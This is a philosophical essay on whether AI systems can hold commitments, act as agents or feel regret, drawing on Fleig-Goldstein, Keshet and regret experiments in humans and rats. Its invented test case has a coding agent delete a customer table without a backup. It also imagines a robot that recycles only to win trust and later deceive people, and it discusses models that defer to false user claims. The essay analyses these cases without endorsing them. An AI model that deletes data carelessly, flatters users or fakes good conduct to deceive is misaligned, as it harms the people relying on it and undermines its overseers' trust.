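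Tables checked: n = min(N, T / c)

Expected correct answers: n × a + (N − n) × 0.5

| Time available | Thorough check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 × 0.95 = 19 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| 30 minutes | 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5 = 14.5 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |

With an hour, the thorough check is better. When we halve the time, the agent can check only ten tables thoroughly, and the quick check becomes better. An agent that keeps using the thorough check after the cut is still as accurate on each table it examines, but it no longer makes the best use of its time.

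### Meta-reflection

Fleig-Goldstein calls the ability to make such switches meta-reflection. A system with this ability keeps its performance resource-optimal by changing its cognitive strategy as its internal constraints change. A constraint is any material fact about a system that impedes its performance, such as a small memory, hunger or misleading text in a model's context window. A deadline is also a constraint because it limits how much the system can think.

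A system with unbounded meta-reflection would stay resource-rational whatever constraints an experimenter added or removed, while one with bounded meta-reflection would do so under only some of these changes. Fleig-Goldstein holds that unbounded meta-reflection is necessary and sufficient for an absolute commitment to a goal, and that when the capacity is bounded, its bounds show how strong the commitment is. The experimenter chooses the goal, so she doesn't have to start by guessing the system's goals.

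He distinguishes meta-reflection from robustness, which in engineering means performing well under many kinds of change. If Portland and Berlin are equally vegan-friendly, a person who stays vegan after moving from one to the other shows robustness but not meta-reflection. A student who does as well in 45 minutes as she used to do in an hour has adapted, but not if only the colour of the exam paper has changed. The change has to make the task harder or open up a better way of doing it. Sometimes the extra effort is hidden, as when a duck keeps its speed against a current by paddling harder under the water. The experimenter then has to look for signs such as longer computing time, or make the task harder still until performance drops.

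We could abuse the notion of a constraint by listing "cannot change its method" among the constraints of the agent that sticks to thorough checks, and then calling that agent resource-rational. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that every system is resource-rational relative to enough constraints, but he requires researchers to identify the material facts that cause an error. This agent would still lack meta-reflection with respect to time.

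Finding the best strategy is harder. In the example, an agent with half an hour could check five tables thoroughly and fifteen quickly, and would expect 16.75 correct answers. If it switched to checking all twenty quickly, it would expect 16. Strictly, it would no longer be resource-rational, but it would be harsh to call it less committed for that reason. Outside such toy cases, the best strategy is usually unknown, so a usable test would have to accept performance close to the best anyone has found.

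### Vegans, dogs and language models

Fleig-Goldstein's main human example is a group of vegans. One eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, another gives in only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. He says that one person is more committed than another if the conditions under which she gives in are a proper subset of those under which the other does. This doesn't rank everybody. If one vegan gives in only to avoid social awkwardness and another only when a restaurant has nothing else, neither set of conditions contains the other.

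Two people might both eat meat on the island for different reasons. One thinks it is wrong but can't hold out, and the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. If a drug made them both more determined, the first might refuse the meat, but the second would still eat it. So the account can distinguish a weak commitment to a strict norm from a firm commitment to a lenient one, at least when someone can find the right intervention. It also preserves Bilgrami's idea that a committed person is prepared to do better.

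On this view, dogs have weak commitments. A well-trained dog may ignore food on the table but take it when the temptation grows or nobody will punish it. Fleig-Goldstein doesn't think training rules out commitment, since a dog that resisted strong temptation would have a stronger commitment. But a dog's commitments are generally too weak for us to hold it responsible. He cites research suggesting that dogs show the "guilty look" because they expect a scolding, not because they recognise a misdeed, since they also show it when they have done nothing wrong.

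He treats language models in much the same way. When a user told OpenAI's GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it often agreed and apologised, but the later GPT-4 held to 6. Fleig-Goldstein sees this as meta-reflection, because GPT-4 put the truth ahead of deferring to the user. As a counterexample, he mentions image generators that produced an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user pointed this out, and produced another elephant. He concludes that language models have genuine but bounded commitments, but Keshet denies that they have any.

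The arithmetic example doesn't show as much as Fleig-Goldstein thinks. By his own standard, maintaining performance counts only if the change made the task harder and the system compensated. GPT-4 may simply have had a firmer disposition to answer "6" whatever anyone said. His examples are also anecdotes about old models, and he acknowledges that newer image generators handle such requests better. Controlled experiments in which models revise their answers are a better guide to how well current models adapt.

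### A chess engine short of time

A chess engine is a simple test of whether meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment. Suppose the engine searches twenty moves deep when it has plenty of time and eight when its clock runs low, and that this is the best use of its remaining time. It changes how it plays as the constraint changes and continues to play as well as it can, so it has a commitment to winning, though perhaps a very limited one.

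Fleig-Goldstein accepts results of this kind. He says that a laptop engages in meta-reflection when it switches to a less demanding method in low-battery mode. He would also call a toaster committed to toasting bread if it kept working when someone unplugged it, fetched bread when it was empty and ordered more online when the bread ran out. He allows that even a stream rerouting around an obstacle might have something like a commitment to flowing downhill. He sees no sharp line in nature between systems with and without commitments, and a weak commitment doesn't make anything a responsible agent. We would soon find the limits of the chess engine's commitment if we broke its clock or set a trap that it fell into every time.

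But the engine's commitment doesn't seem to be merely weak. We could improve the engine until it kept pursuing victory despite broken clocks, damaged memory and every known trap, and it still might not treat a careless loss as something it ought to have avoided. Bilgrami would ask whether it was prepared to accept criticism, and winning more games doesn't make it more prepared to do so.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict raises the same problem for people. He might be resourceful in getting the drug, finding a new dealer when the old one disappears and new ways to pay when his money runs out. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, he has at least a bounded commitment to taking it. Yet he thinks he ought not to take it, and most of us would say he has no such commitment. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the unwilling addict would stop if his craving went away, whereas a willing addict would try to bring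 it back. But this only makes the unwilling addict's commitment weaker than the willing addict's. Fleig-Goldstein himself says that potential addicts aren't committed to using just because they are disposed to become users. He argues for sufficiency on the grounds that meta-reflection produces both resilience and improvement, but an agent can have both while pursuing something it rejects.

### A sincere person who cannot adapt

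To test whether meta-reflection is necessary, imagine a man with a brain injury who has promised to visit a friend every Sunday. He always takes the same bus. When the route closes, he can't work out another way to get there, so he waits at the old stop every week. He is ashamed of missing the visits, accepts his friend's complaints and keeps trying. He is committed by Bilgrami's standard, but he can't change his strategy.

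Fleig-Goldstein says that a system that gives up as soon as things get difficult has at most a "flimsy aspiration". He would probably reply that the man does have bounded meta-reflection. The man would take the new route if somebody explained it or drew him a map, so he does better when a constraint is removed. Asking for directions would also be a change of strategy. But if his injury were so severe that no map helped and he no longer thought of asking, nothing we could observe in his travels would show a commitment, though his shame and his efforts still might.

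This suggests that adaptation matters more to a person's reliability than to his commitment. Fleig-Goldstein argues that social life needs dependable partners, and that a system that keeps a norm only in ideal conditions isn't one. That is a good reason not to make the injured man responsible for anybody's medicine, but it doesn't give us reason to doubt that he means to keep his promise.

Meta-reflection is therefore useful evidence of commitment, but I don't think it is necessary or sufficient. It is most convincing when it comes with a readiness to accept criticism, which the injured man has, unlike the chess engine.

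### Apologies and deception

Fleig-Goldstein considers the objection that a committed agent must also own up to its failures. He grants that language models often do this badly. After a user points out a serious mistake, a model may reply "That's an excellent observation" when it should have apologised. He isn't sure that more meta-reflection would fix this. A developer can train a model to apologise endlessly, but he thinks an agent needs meta-reflection to tell an error apart from a new point in the discussion. He adds that an apology is sincere only if it rests on other commitments, such as honesty, so an agent could adapt very well and still apologise insincerely.

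An agent might also fake its good conduct. Fleig-Goldstein imagines a robot that recycles only to win people's trust and deceive them later. He says it does have a bounded commitment to recycling, as a means to a larger commitment to deceive. If meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, then observing it under certain conditions proves that the agent had a commitment under those conditions, and we need induction only to predict its behavior under new ones. The proof is secure but not very informative, because an owner deciding whether to trust the robot cares most about the new conditions.

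### Which failures we should tolerate

Since nobody keeps a norm under all conditions, Fleig-Goldstein thinks we must decide which constraints excuse a failure. He illustrates this with drivers who miss a change in the speed limit.

| Constraint behind the failure | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Wrong but not blameworthy | Another car was overtaking dangerously |
| Forgivable | Wrong and blameworthy, but the driver is still competent | The driver was upset about work |
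| Competence-undermining | Wrong, but the driver is no longer morally accountable | The driver was drunk, and drives drunk twice more |

The classification depends mainly on whether the agent could improve. Nobody can have a perfect memory, so we excuse some forgetting. A distracted driver can learn to concentrate, so we fine her and let her keep her licence. The first row of the table corresponds roughly to Strawson's excuses and the last to his exemptions. But exempting the persistent drunk driver from blame seems odd, since most people would blame him more each time. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this consequence and thinks that someone who persistently fails to adjust lacks the capacity to do so. On his view, we may take away the driver's licence or confine him because he is incompetent, not because he deserves to suffer.

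He argues that we need new lists for AI systems because their failures are unlike ours. For example, models sometimes lose track of information in the middle of a long text, and an image classifier can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign after a tiny change to the image. A low error rate isn't enough by itself. We wouldn't accept a pocket calculator that was wrong once in a hundred times, although we might accept that rate from a model doing other work.

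### Is the agent committed to keeping data safe?

One backup under ordinary conditions is consistent with a commitment to keeping data recoverable, but it isn't enough to show that the agent has one. A better test would make backups harder, for example by nearly filling the disk so that the agent can't copy the whole table. A committed agent might copy only the customer records, use another server, ask the owner or leave the table alone. If the user is in a hurry, it might explain what the deletion would put at risk. If the user later gives it a larger disk, it should go back to making full copies.

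The engineer's rule can't do any of this. Text in the context or a saved note could support a commitment if the agent used it to find new ways of protecting data. But in the hypothetical test, the agent sometimes changed its choice when the experimenter only reworded the task. Rewording doesn't make backing up data any harder, so the agent's commitment is at best weak, with limits we wouldn't expect in a careful person.

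How the agent responds to criticism also matters. Suppose its owner says it should have looked inside the customer table before deleting it. A committed agent would look inside other tables before deleting them, and would save a note if it knew that its context wouldn't last. If it apologises and then deletes the next table unopened, we should treat its apology like the image generator's apology after the second elephant. If it can't do better however often people correct it, Fleig-Goldstein would call the constraint competence-undermining and say that the agent depends on human monitoring. Its owner should then take Strawson's objective attitude and restrict what it can delete.

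## The case that language models do not act at all

We can take Strawson's objective attitude towards a toddler or a dog without denying that it does things. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion, goes further and denies that language models are genuine agents. People can judge a model's outputs correct or incorrect, but on his view the model doesn't choose them, stand by them or answer for them. If he is right, the coding agent didn't delete the customer table in the way a careless employee might have, and it has nothing to regret.

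### The argument in five steps

Keshet's argument concerns systems built on the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. It runs:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its actions as its own, which Keshet calls self-attributed action.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for moral responsibility.
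4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Transformer-based systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives a friend with someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver expresses a commitment, though a bad one, and we can blame him for it. For the second premise, Keshet gives the example of a woman who intends to keep a promise. She understands that she has bound herself to do something, she can tell later whether she has done it, and she can stand by her conduct or disown it.

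The conclusion about responsibility follows without the third premise, and even if models lack only one of the two things the second premise requires. A critic who accepts the first two premises therefore has to show that a model could have both.

### Dogs and thermometers

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which need not involve doing anything on purpose. Keshet illustrates intrinsic intentionality with a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard." Her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but its intentionality is derived, because it comes only from how users and designers interpret the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken.

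Keshet relies on two older arguments to show that language models are like the thermometer. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Searle could answer correctly that the man didn't eat it, without knowing that the story was about hamburgers. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He thinks we say that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature only because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

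The other argument is Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word is defined only by other Chinese words, so the learner never connects any of them to things in the world.

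Keshet uses the two arguments together, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that they differ. Searle's argument is about understanding and applies to every kind of program. Harnad's is only about meaning, and he had in mind older systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He also thought the problem could be solved. According to *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, he wanted to add representations that resemble what the senses deliver, and others that pick out what all members of a category share.

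This matters because Keshet's details about transformers are unnecessary if Searle is right. Searle thinks intentionality depends on the biology of the brain, as lactation depends on the biology of the body. On his view, simulating thought no more produces thought than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. Keshet stays neutral about what intentionality ultimately is, so he doesn't commit himself to this view. His argument then has to rest on Harnad's narrower problem, which a language model might be able to solve.

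### Meaning for whom?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models do solve this problem, which takes a new form in language models because they compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They argue that a model's internal states must be connected in the right way to the things they refer to. They claim that some models have this connection through their causal history, particularly models fine-tuned on human feedback. In their view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They don't claim that models understand anything.

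List also cites evidence from inside the models. Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models had learned representations of space and time that stayed stable when the prompt changed, including individual artificial neurons that reliably encoded coordinates. Keshet observes that a model's training objective rewards it for capturing regularities in language, not for truth. But natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for truth as such either. List agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that a system might develop beliefs as a by-product of learning to predict text, because an accurate map of the world is useful.

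The coding agent may have been mistaken about the customer table, like the person who thought she saw a dog, or it may only have malfunctioned, like the thermometer. Unlike a thermometer, an agent with the right tools could open the table, find the customer records and change its plan. Leighton (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that disputes over whether language models really speak confuse different dimensions of meaning and agency. He builds on Huw Price's distinction between representations that track the environment and representations that play a role in inference. The agent's phrase "customer table" could do both. Keshet could grant this and still deny that the phrase means anything to the agent.

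Keshet's argument therefore depends on what it takes for something to have meaning for a system. He says that the thermometer doesn't experience or understand temperature, but he doesn't say whether meaning requires experience. If it does, his fourth premise is partly a claim about consciousness. If meaning requires only that the system use a state to guide its behaviour and correct that state when it turns out to be wrong, some language model agents may already meet the requirement.

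The same gap weakens his reply to functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, not the material that realises it. Keshet argues that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't guarantee that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so they can deny that a giant list of prepared answers has beliefs. Keshet also says that the right organisation isn't enough without intrinsic meaning, but functionalists think the right organisation gives a state its meaning.

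Keshet replies to defenders of the intentional stance that we may find it useful to treat a system as if it had beliefs even if it has none. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines agency by successful prediction. It doesn't refute List, who treats the success of explanations that appeal to beliefs only as evidence of agency.

### How much freedom does Keshet require?

Keshet first defines free will as the capacity to determine one's actions in a way that isn't reducible to external causes alone. He cites the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom freedom includes the ability to transcend one's circumstances. This seems to be a stronger requirement than compatibilists set. If it means that a free choice can't be determined by prior causes, then no human in a deterministic world has ever chosen freely.

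When he defends the third premise, however, Keshet says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, but consists in acting for reasons, regarding one's actions as one's own and having a form of control over them. His sources for this include Fischer, who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism, and Robert Kane, who thinks free will isn't. In an appendix he says that his account is consistent with compatibilism.

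The argument needs only this weaker idea. A compatibilist can also accept the first definition if it means that some of the causes of a free action are the agent's own reasons. But then Keshet can't disqualify language models just because training fixed their dispositions. He has to show that they fail the tests compatibilists apply to people. He claims they do, because they don't recognise reasons as reasons or endorse their outputs, and because statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern their behaviour.

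### Probabilities and reasons

The contrast between correlations and reasons is hard to maintain. As List argues, a correct lower-level description of a system doesn't make a higher-level description false, so a model whose outputs follow from token probabilities could still act for reasons.

Probabilities can even help us measure how responsive a model is to reasons. Let

E = P(caution | someone needs the table) − P(caution | nobody needs it)

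In the invented test, the coding agent acted cautiously in six of the ten tasks that gave it a reason for caution and in one of the ten that didn't, so the estimate of E is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This is a statistical correlation, but we would also expect it if the agent responded to the reason. If the effect persisted after rewording, Keshet couldn't dismiss it just by pointing out that the model computes probabilities.

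Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing. But suppose a woman considers every café in town, rules out all but two and tosses a coin between them. She made a choice when she ruled out the others, even though the toss wasn't one. If a language model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that makes a backup very probable in one context and very improbable in another, not in the random draw that follows. Keshet's list of sampling strategies even includes greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

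*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) reports that the options models sample shift from the statistical norm towards an ideal implicit in the model, and compares this to human decision-making. The ideal may still mean nothing to the model, but the finding suggests that sampling does more than reproduce how often things occur.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Keshet also supports his fourth premise with an account of training. In a method called teacher forcing, the model learns to predict each token of a human text from the preceding tokens in that text rather than from its own earlier predictions. According to Keshet, the model therefore learns without generating text autonomously or correcting itself, and sampling begins only after training.

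This describes the first stage of training but not reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own sampled outputs. In simplified form, the two stages maximise different quantities:

Prediction: Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), where x is a text from the training data

Reinforcement: E[R(y)], where the model itself generates the output y, and R(y) is its score

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the same task, and three of them pass an automatic test. The training algorithm makes outputs like those three more probable. If the model made an error halfway through one of them and then fixed it, the fix becomes more probable too. This is part of how developers train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Keshet discusses reasoning models but considers only techniques for using a finished model, such as generating several answers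 and keeping the most common one.

His claims that models learn without sampling and without practice at correcting themselves are therefore false of reasoning models. His claim that the objective captures only regularities in language is also false of them, and this is the most important error. Whether a program passes a test isn't a fact about how people use words, so the test connects the model's training to something beyond text. That weakens the argument from Harnad's dictionary that the model can only relate symbols to other symbols. It also removes some of the support for the part of the fourth premise about intrinsic intentionality, though Searle would presumably say that the score is just one more symbol.

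The first three premises are unaffected because they aren't about training. A random draw during training is still not a choice. The score also comes from outside the model, and Keshet already argues that selecting answers by an external score isn't the same as recognising a reason. A model can also get a high score without regarding its output as something it did.

The claim about self-attributed action is therefore harder to answer. Keshet says that a model may assert that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two statements. This is overstated, since a user can show the model both statements and ask which one it accepts. But if the statements come from separate sessions, the model normally has no record that it made both.

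*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, observes that before language models, anything that could give reasons for its conduct could also be held to account for it, so we never had to ask whether something could do one without the other. One commenter replies that language models can't be responsible for anything, partly because they have no ongoing existence as a coherent thing. A memory file gives an agent a little continuity. If an agent found an earlier promise in its file and kept it when breaking it would have been easier, that would be some evidence of self-attributed action in that agent, but not in transformers generally.

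### Agency without experience

If meaning requires experience, Keshet's argument depends on whether something without consciousness can act. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it can. She imagines helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent but has no subjective experience. The robot can still have what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information is available to its memory and reasoning. She asks whether the robot would have to lack anything that moral agency requires.

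Drivers often brake and steer without being aware of every movement. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country may rely on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, though having it doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any desire for it.

Semler then considers Rodogno's argument that nobody can fully grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions, just as a blind person with a colour-detecting device couldn't fully grasp redness. Semler replies that the blind person could still learn how colours affect people's moods, and that it is implausible to say she has no concept of red. Likewise, a robot that had never felt pain could know that people want to avoid it, how it changes their behaviour and that causing it is bad.

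Semler's example of responding to moral reasons is a man with two ways home who would injure a bystander if he took the shorter one. He has to notice this, count it as a reason against the shorter route and be able to change his route because of it. She calls this last ability "regulative control", but she means roughly what Fischer means by reasons-responsiveness. Véliz, who thinks algorithms are "moral zombies", objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of reasons. Semler answers that people can reason their way to a moral decision without such a feeling, and sometimes have to decide against what they feel.

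These examples show that particular beliefs and desires needn't involve any experience, but the driver and the teacher are conscious people, so the examples don't show that a being with no experience at all could have beliefs and desires. Véliz thinks a moral agent needs at least some sense of pleasure and pain. Semler acknowledges that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She also appeals to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but experiences nothing, but her opponents could deny that a zombie has beliefs. She is more persuasive when she asks them to explain what experience adds, since a robot could get the same information in other ways. But she doesn't think simple chatbots are moral agents.

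One can also deny that current AI systems are agents without appealing to consciousness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, say that a bacterium has basic agency when it swims towards nutrients, even without conscious awareness. They argue that current AI systems lack even this, because these systems pursue objectives that designers set in advance and can't adapt to new situations as living things do. But a bacterium didn't choose its goals either. Unlike a language model, it has something at stake, because it may die if it fails. That difference is important, but it doesn't show that a language model isn't pursuing a goal when it reads an error message and changes its plan.

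*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* requires consciousness only for revising one's ultimate ends, which is where such a requirement seems most plausible. We can give up an ordinary goal when we find that it doesn't serve some further goal, but an ultimate end serves no further goal. People often abandon an ultimate end because of a feeling, for example when a success they worked towards for years leaves them feeling empty. But they also abandon one ultimate end because it conflicts with others, and it isn't obvious why that would take consciousness. The paper cites Eddy Nahmias's findings about the role of reactive attitudes when people ascribe free will, but those findings concern the people doing the ascribing, not what it takes to revise a goal.

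List separates free will from consciousness partly because he prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions. He accepts that many or most free agents are conscious. His definitions can't rule out that agency requires consciousness, but Keshet hasn't proved it.

### Did the agent delete the table?

Keshet would say that the deletion was an output of the company's software, and that the people and institutions that designed, deployed and used it are responsible. But the deletion wasn't much like a seizure, which can happen whatever reasons there are against it, because in the invented test the agent was much less likely to delete a table at once when it had a reason not to. It wasn't much like a faulty thermometer reading either, because the agent found the log and restored the right table when the error message arrived.

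We can therefore reasonably say that the agent deleted the table by mistake, in the modest sense in which a dog might dig up the wrong flower bed by mistake. We would have to withdraw this claim if action turned out to require consciousness and the agent had none. We should also be less confident in it because rewording the task sometimes changed what the agent did.

We don't hold the dog morally responsible for the flower bed, and Keshet may be right that we shouldn't hold the agent responsible for deleting the table. The agent wrote "I should have made a backup", but it could have learned from human text to use "I" in such sentences without regarding the deletion as its own. Unless it goes on to treat the deletion as something it did, we have no good evidence that it attributes the action to itself, and the company should answer for the lost records.

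## What regret is, and how it is detected without words

A language model can write words of regret whether or not it regrets anything. An animal might regret something and be unable to say so, so scientists look for regret in what animals choose, where they look and how their brains respond. Similar methods work on people, whose words aren't always reliable either. Most of this research fits a definition of regret as a negative appraisal of one's own choice, made by comparing its outcome with what another choice would have brought.

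### Disappointment, guilt, remorse and agent-regret

Suppose a human administrator loses a table of customer records. If a disk failed, she will be disappointed because things went worse than she had hoped, though no choice of hers caused the loss. If she deleted the table without making a backup when she could have, she may regret what she did. Guilt involves the thought that she violated a norm, such as her employer's rule about backups. Remorse is closer to guilt than to regret, but it focuses on the harm, so she would be pained by what she had done to the customers and want to make up for it.

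Regret and guilt can occur separately. An investor who sold her shares a week too early regrets the sale without feeling guilty, since she wronged nobody. Someone who broke a promise in order to save a life may feel guilty and still be glad he broke it.

In his essay "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who saw the accident regrets it, but the driver feels something the onlookers don't, because he was the one who did it. Williams calls this agent-regret. People will rightly tell the driver that he isn't to blame, but Williams thinks we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver may also want to do something for the child's family.

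Agent-regret doesn't quite fit the definition above, because the driver needn't think that he chose badly. If the coding agent could not have found out what was in the table, remorse would be out of place, and a person in its position would feel something more like agent-regret. But agent-regret also requires the agent to regard the deletion as its own act, and Keshet denies that a language model can do this.

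### The parts of regret

Someone who regrets a choice and learns from it recognises that the outcome is bad, attributes it to her own choice, compares it with what a rejected option would have brought, cares about the difference, and chooses differently later. Choosing differently is a usual effect of regret but not strictly part of it, since a dying man can regret a marriage even though he will never have the chance to choose again.

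Later choices are the easiest part of regret to observe. An agent that tries to repair or avoid an outcome gives us some reason to think it recognises the outcome as bad. To test for comparison, an experimenter can keep the outcome the same and vary what the agent learns about the option it rejected. To test for attribution, she can vary who made the choice. Caring is the hardest part to detect. If an agent gives something up to avoid a repetition, that can show that the difference between the actual outcome and the rejected option's outcome affects what it does, but not whether the difference feels like anything.

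### Two wheels

*The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) used a gambling game to separate regret from disappointment. Each player saw two wheels on a screen and picked one. Each wheel had two sectors worth different amounts, drawn from +200, +50, −50 and −200 French francs, and the size of a sector showed how likely the arrow was to stop there. After each spin, the player rated how she felt from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy).

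In some blocks of trials, an arrow spun only on the chosen wheel. A player who lost 50 could see that the same wheel might have paid 200, which is disappointing. In other blocks, arrows spun on both wheels, so she could also see what the other wheel would have given her. Losing 50 made the 18 healthy players very unhappy if the other wheel had won 200, but left them roughly indifferent if it had lost 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel had paid more. Players felt worse about missing 200 on the rejected wheel than on the chosen one, and Camille and colleagues regard this difference as characteristic of regret. Players' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, also rose more when they saw both results.

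Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eye sockets, felt the same whatever the result on the rejected wheel. They were still happier when they won than when they lost, and they used the full range of the scale. When they lost, they also seemed somewhat sadder if their own wheel might have paid 200, though this effect wasn't statistically significant. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes showed normal regret.

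The researchers then asked whether players chose so as to avoid regret. Let x1 and y1 be the better and worse outcomes of the first wheel, and x2 and y2 those of the second. The researchers measured how far the prospect of regret favoured the first wheel by

r = |y2 − x1| − |y1 − x2|

The first term is the regret a player would feel if she chose the second wheel and everything went wrong, so that her wheel gave its worse result and the other its better one. The second term is the same for choosing the first wheel. As an invented example, suppose the first wheel pays 200 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise loses 50, while the second pays 50 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise loses 200. On average, both pay nothing. But

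r = |−200 − 200| − |−50 − 50| = 400 − 100 = 300

so someone who wants to avoid regret should choose the first. In the statistical model that Camille and colleagues fitted to the healthy players' choices, r had a coefficient of 0.0080. A value of 300 therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the first wheel by about e^2.4, or 11. The patients' coefficient was 0.0020, which didn't differ significantly from zero. Both groups gave similar weight to the average payoff, so the patients weren't indifferent to money. The healthy players ended up with an average gain of about 367 francs, while the patients lost 110.

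Five patients are a small group, but the gap between the two coefficients is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Which part of regret the patients lacked is less clear. The experimenter checked that they had registered the results, but they may not have compared the two wheels, or they may have compared them and not cared, or they may not have seen the outcome as their own doing. Camille and colleagues favour the last explanation.

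Other experiments tested attribution more directly. *Understanding Others' Regret* compared trials in which people chose a gamble with trials in which a computer chose at random. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review, reports that the amygdala, a brain region, responded more strongly to regrettable outcomes when people were more responsible for them.

In *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues scanned people's brains during a similar game. The greater the regret, the more active the medial orbitofrontal cortex became, along with two other regions. As the experiment went on, players increasingly avoided choices they might regret, and a similar pattern of activity appeared just before they chose, as if they were anticipating the regret. *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* used weak electrical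 currents to influence the same region, and one arrangement of the electrodes reduced the regret that people reported. This is evidence that the region helps cause regret and isn't merely active at the same time.

Players couldn't have known where the arrows would stop, so many must have regretted sensible bets. Regret in this research therefore doesn't imply that the person made an avoidable mistake.

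### Restaurant row

Rats can't rate their feelings, so Steiner and Redish (2014), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret*, put rats in a situation that should produce regret and looked for its effects. Four rats ran around a ring with four "restaurants", each serving one flavor of pellet (banana, cherry, chocolate or plain). When a rat arrived at one, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait for food. It could wait or run on to the next restaurant. Each session lasted an hour, so waiting at one restaurant left less time for the others.

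The rats had stable preferences, so the researchers could classify each offer as good or bad for a particular rat. For example, a rat might usually wait up to 18 seconds for cherry and skip longer delays. Occasionally, a rat skipped a good offer and then met a bad one. In one case, a rat with a limit of 18 seconds for both cherry and banana skipped cherry at 8 seconds, then found that banana would take 25. The researchers compared such cases with two other kinds.

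| Case | First offer | What the rat did | Second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible regret | Good | Skipped it | Bad |
| First control | Good | Waited and ate | Bad |
| Second control | Bad | Skipped it | Bad |

In the first control, the rat received the same offers but had made no mistake. In the second, it had rightly skipped an offer and then received a bad one. The rat should be disappointed in both, but have nothing to regret.

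After a mistake, the rats tended to pause and look back towards the restaurant they had skipped, which they didn't tend to do in the controls. They were also more likely to accept the long wait, and when the food came, they spent about 15 seconds on it instead of the usual 25 before moving on.

Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 951 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and 633 in the ventral striatum, another region involved in valuing outcomes. They worked out which patterns of activity went with arriving at each restaurant, then looked for those patterns at other times. After a mistake, the pattern for the skipped restaurant became stronger than the others. The pattern for arriving at that restaurant, where the rat had made its choice, was much clearer than the pattern for receiving the food. This resembles human regret, since people report regretting what they did more than what they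 missed.

The same researchers had found something similar in an earlier maze study, *The Road Not Taken* (2012). When rats chose the wrong feeding site and found no food, activity in their orbitofrontal cortex switched to representing the site where they would have found food.

Rats in the first control had just eaten, so they may have been less willing to wait because they were less hungry. The second control avoids this problem because those rats had also skipped the first offer, but the difference in willingness to wait fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The looking back and the neural activity are better evidence that the rats were comparing the bad offer with the one they had missed.

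A human version of the task makes the change in later choices harder to interpret. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people moved through a virtual world where the offers were films or sweets. After skipping a good offer and meeting a bad one, they were less likely to accept the bad one than in the control cases, whereas rats had been more likely to. They also paused less. Because possible regret cases differed from controls in opposite directions in the two species, accepting a bad offer can't by itself be a sign of regret.

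### Did the rats feel bad?

The philosophical objection to calling the rats' state regret is that Steiner and Redish defined regret too thinly, as the recognition that another option would have turned out better. In *Brother Rat?*, Nedelisky (2014) imagines that you often walk to a restaurant and one day notice a shortcut that would have saved ten minutes each time. You recognise your mistake and will take the shortcut in future, but you may just laugh about it. Nedelisky concludes that the rats learned from a mistake by thinking about a past action, and that nothing in the experiment showed they felt bad about it.

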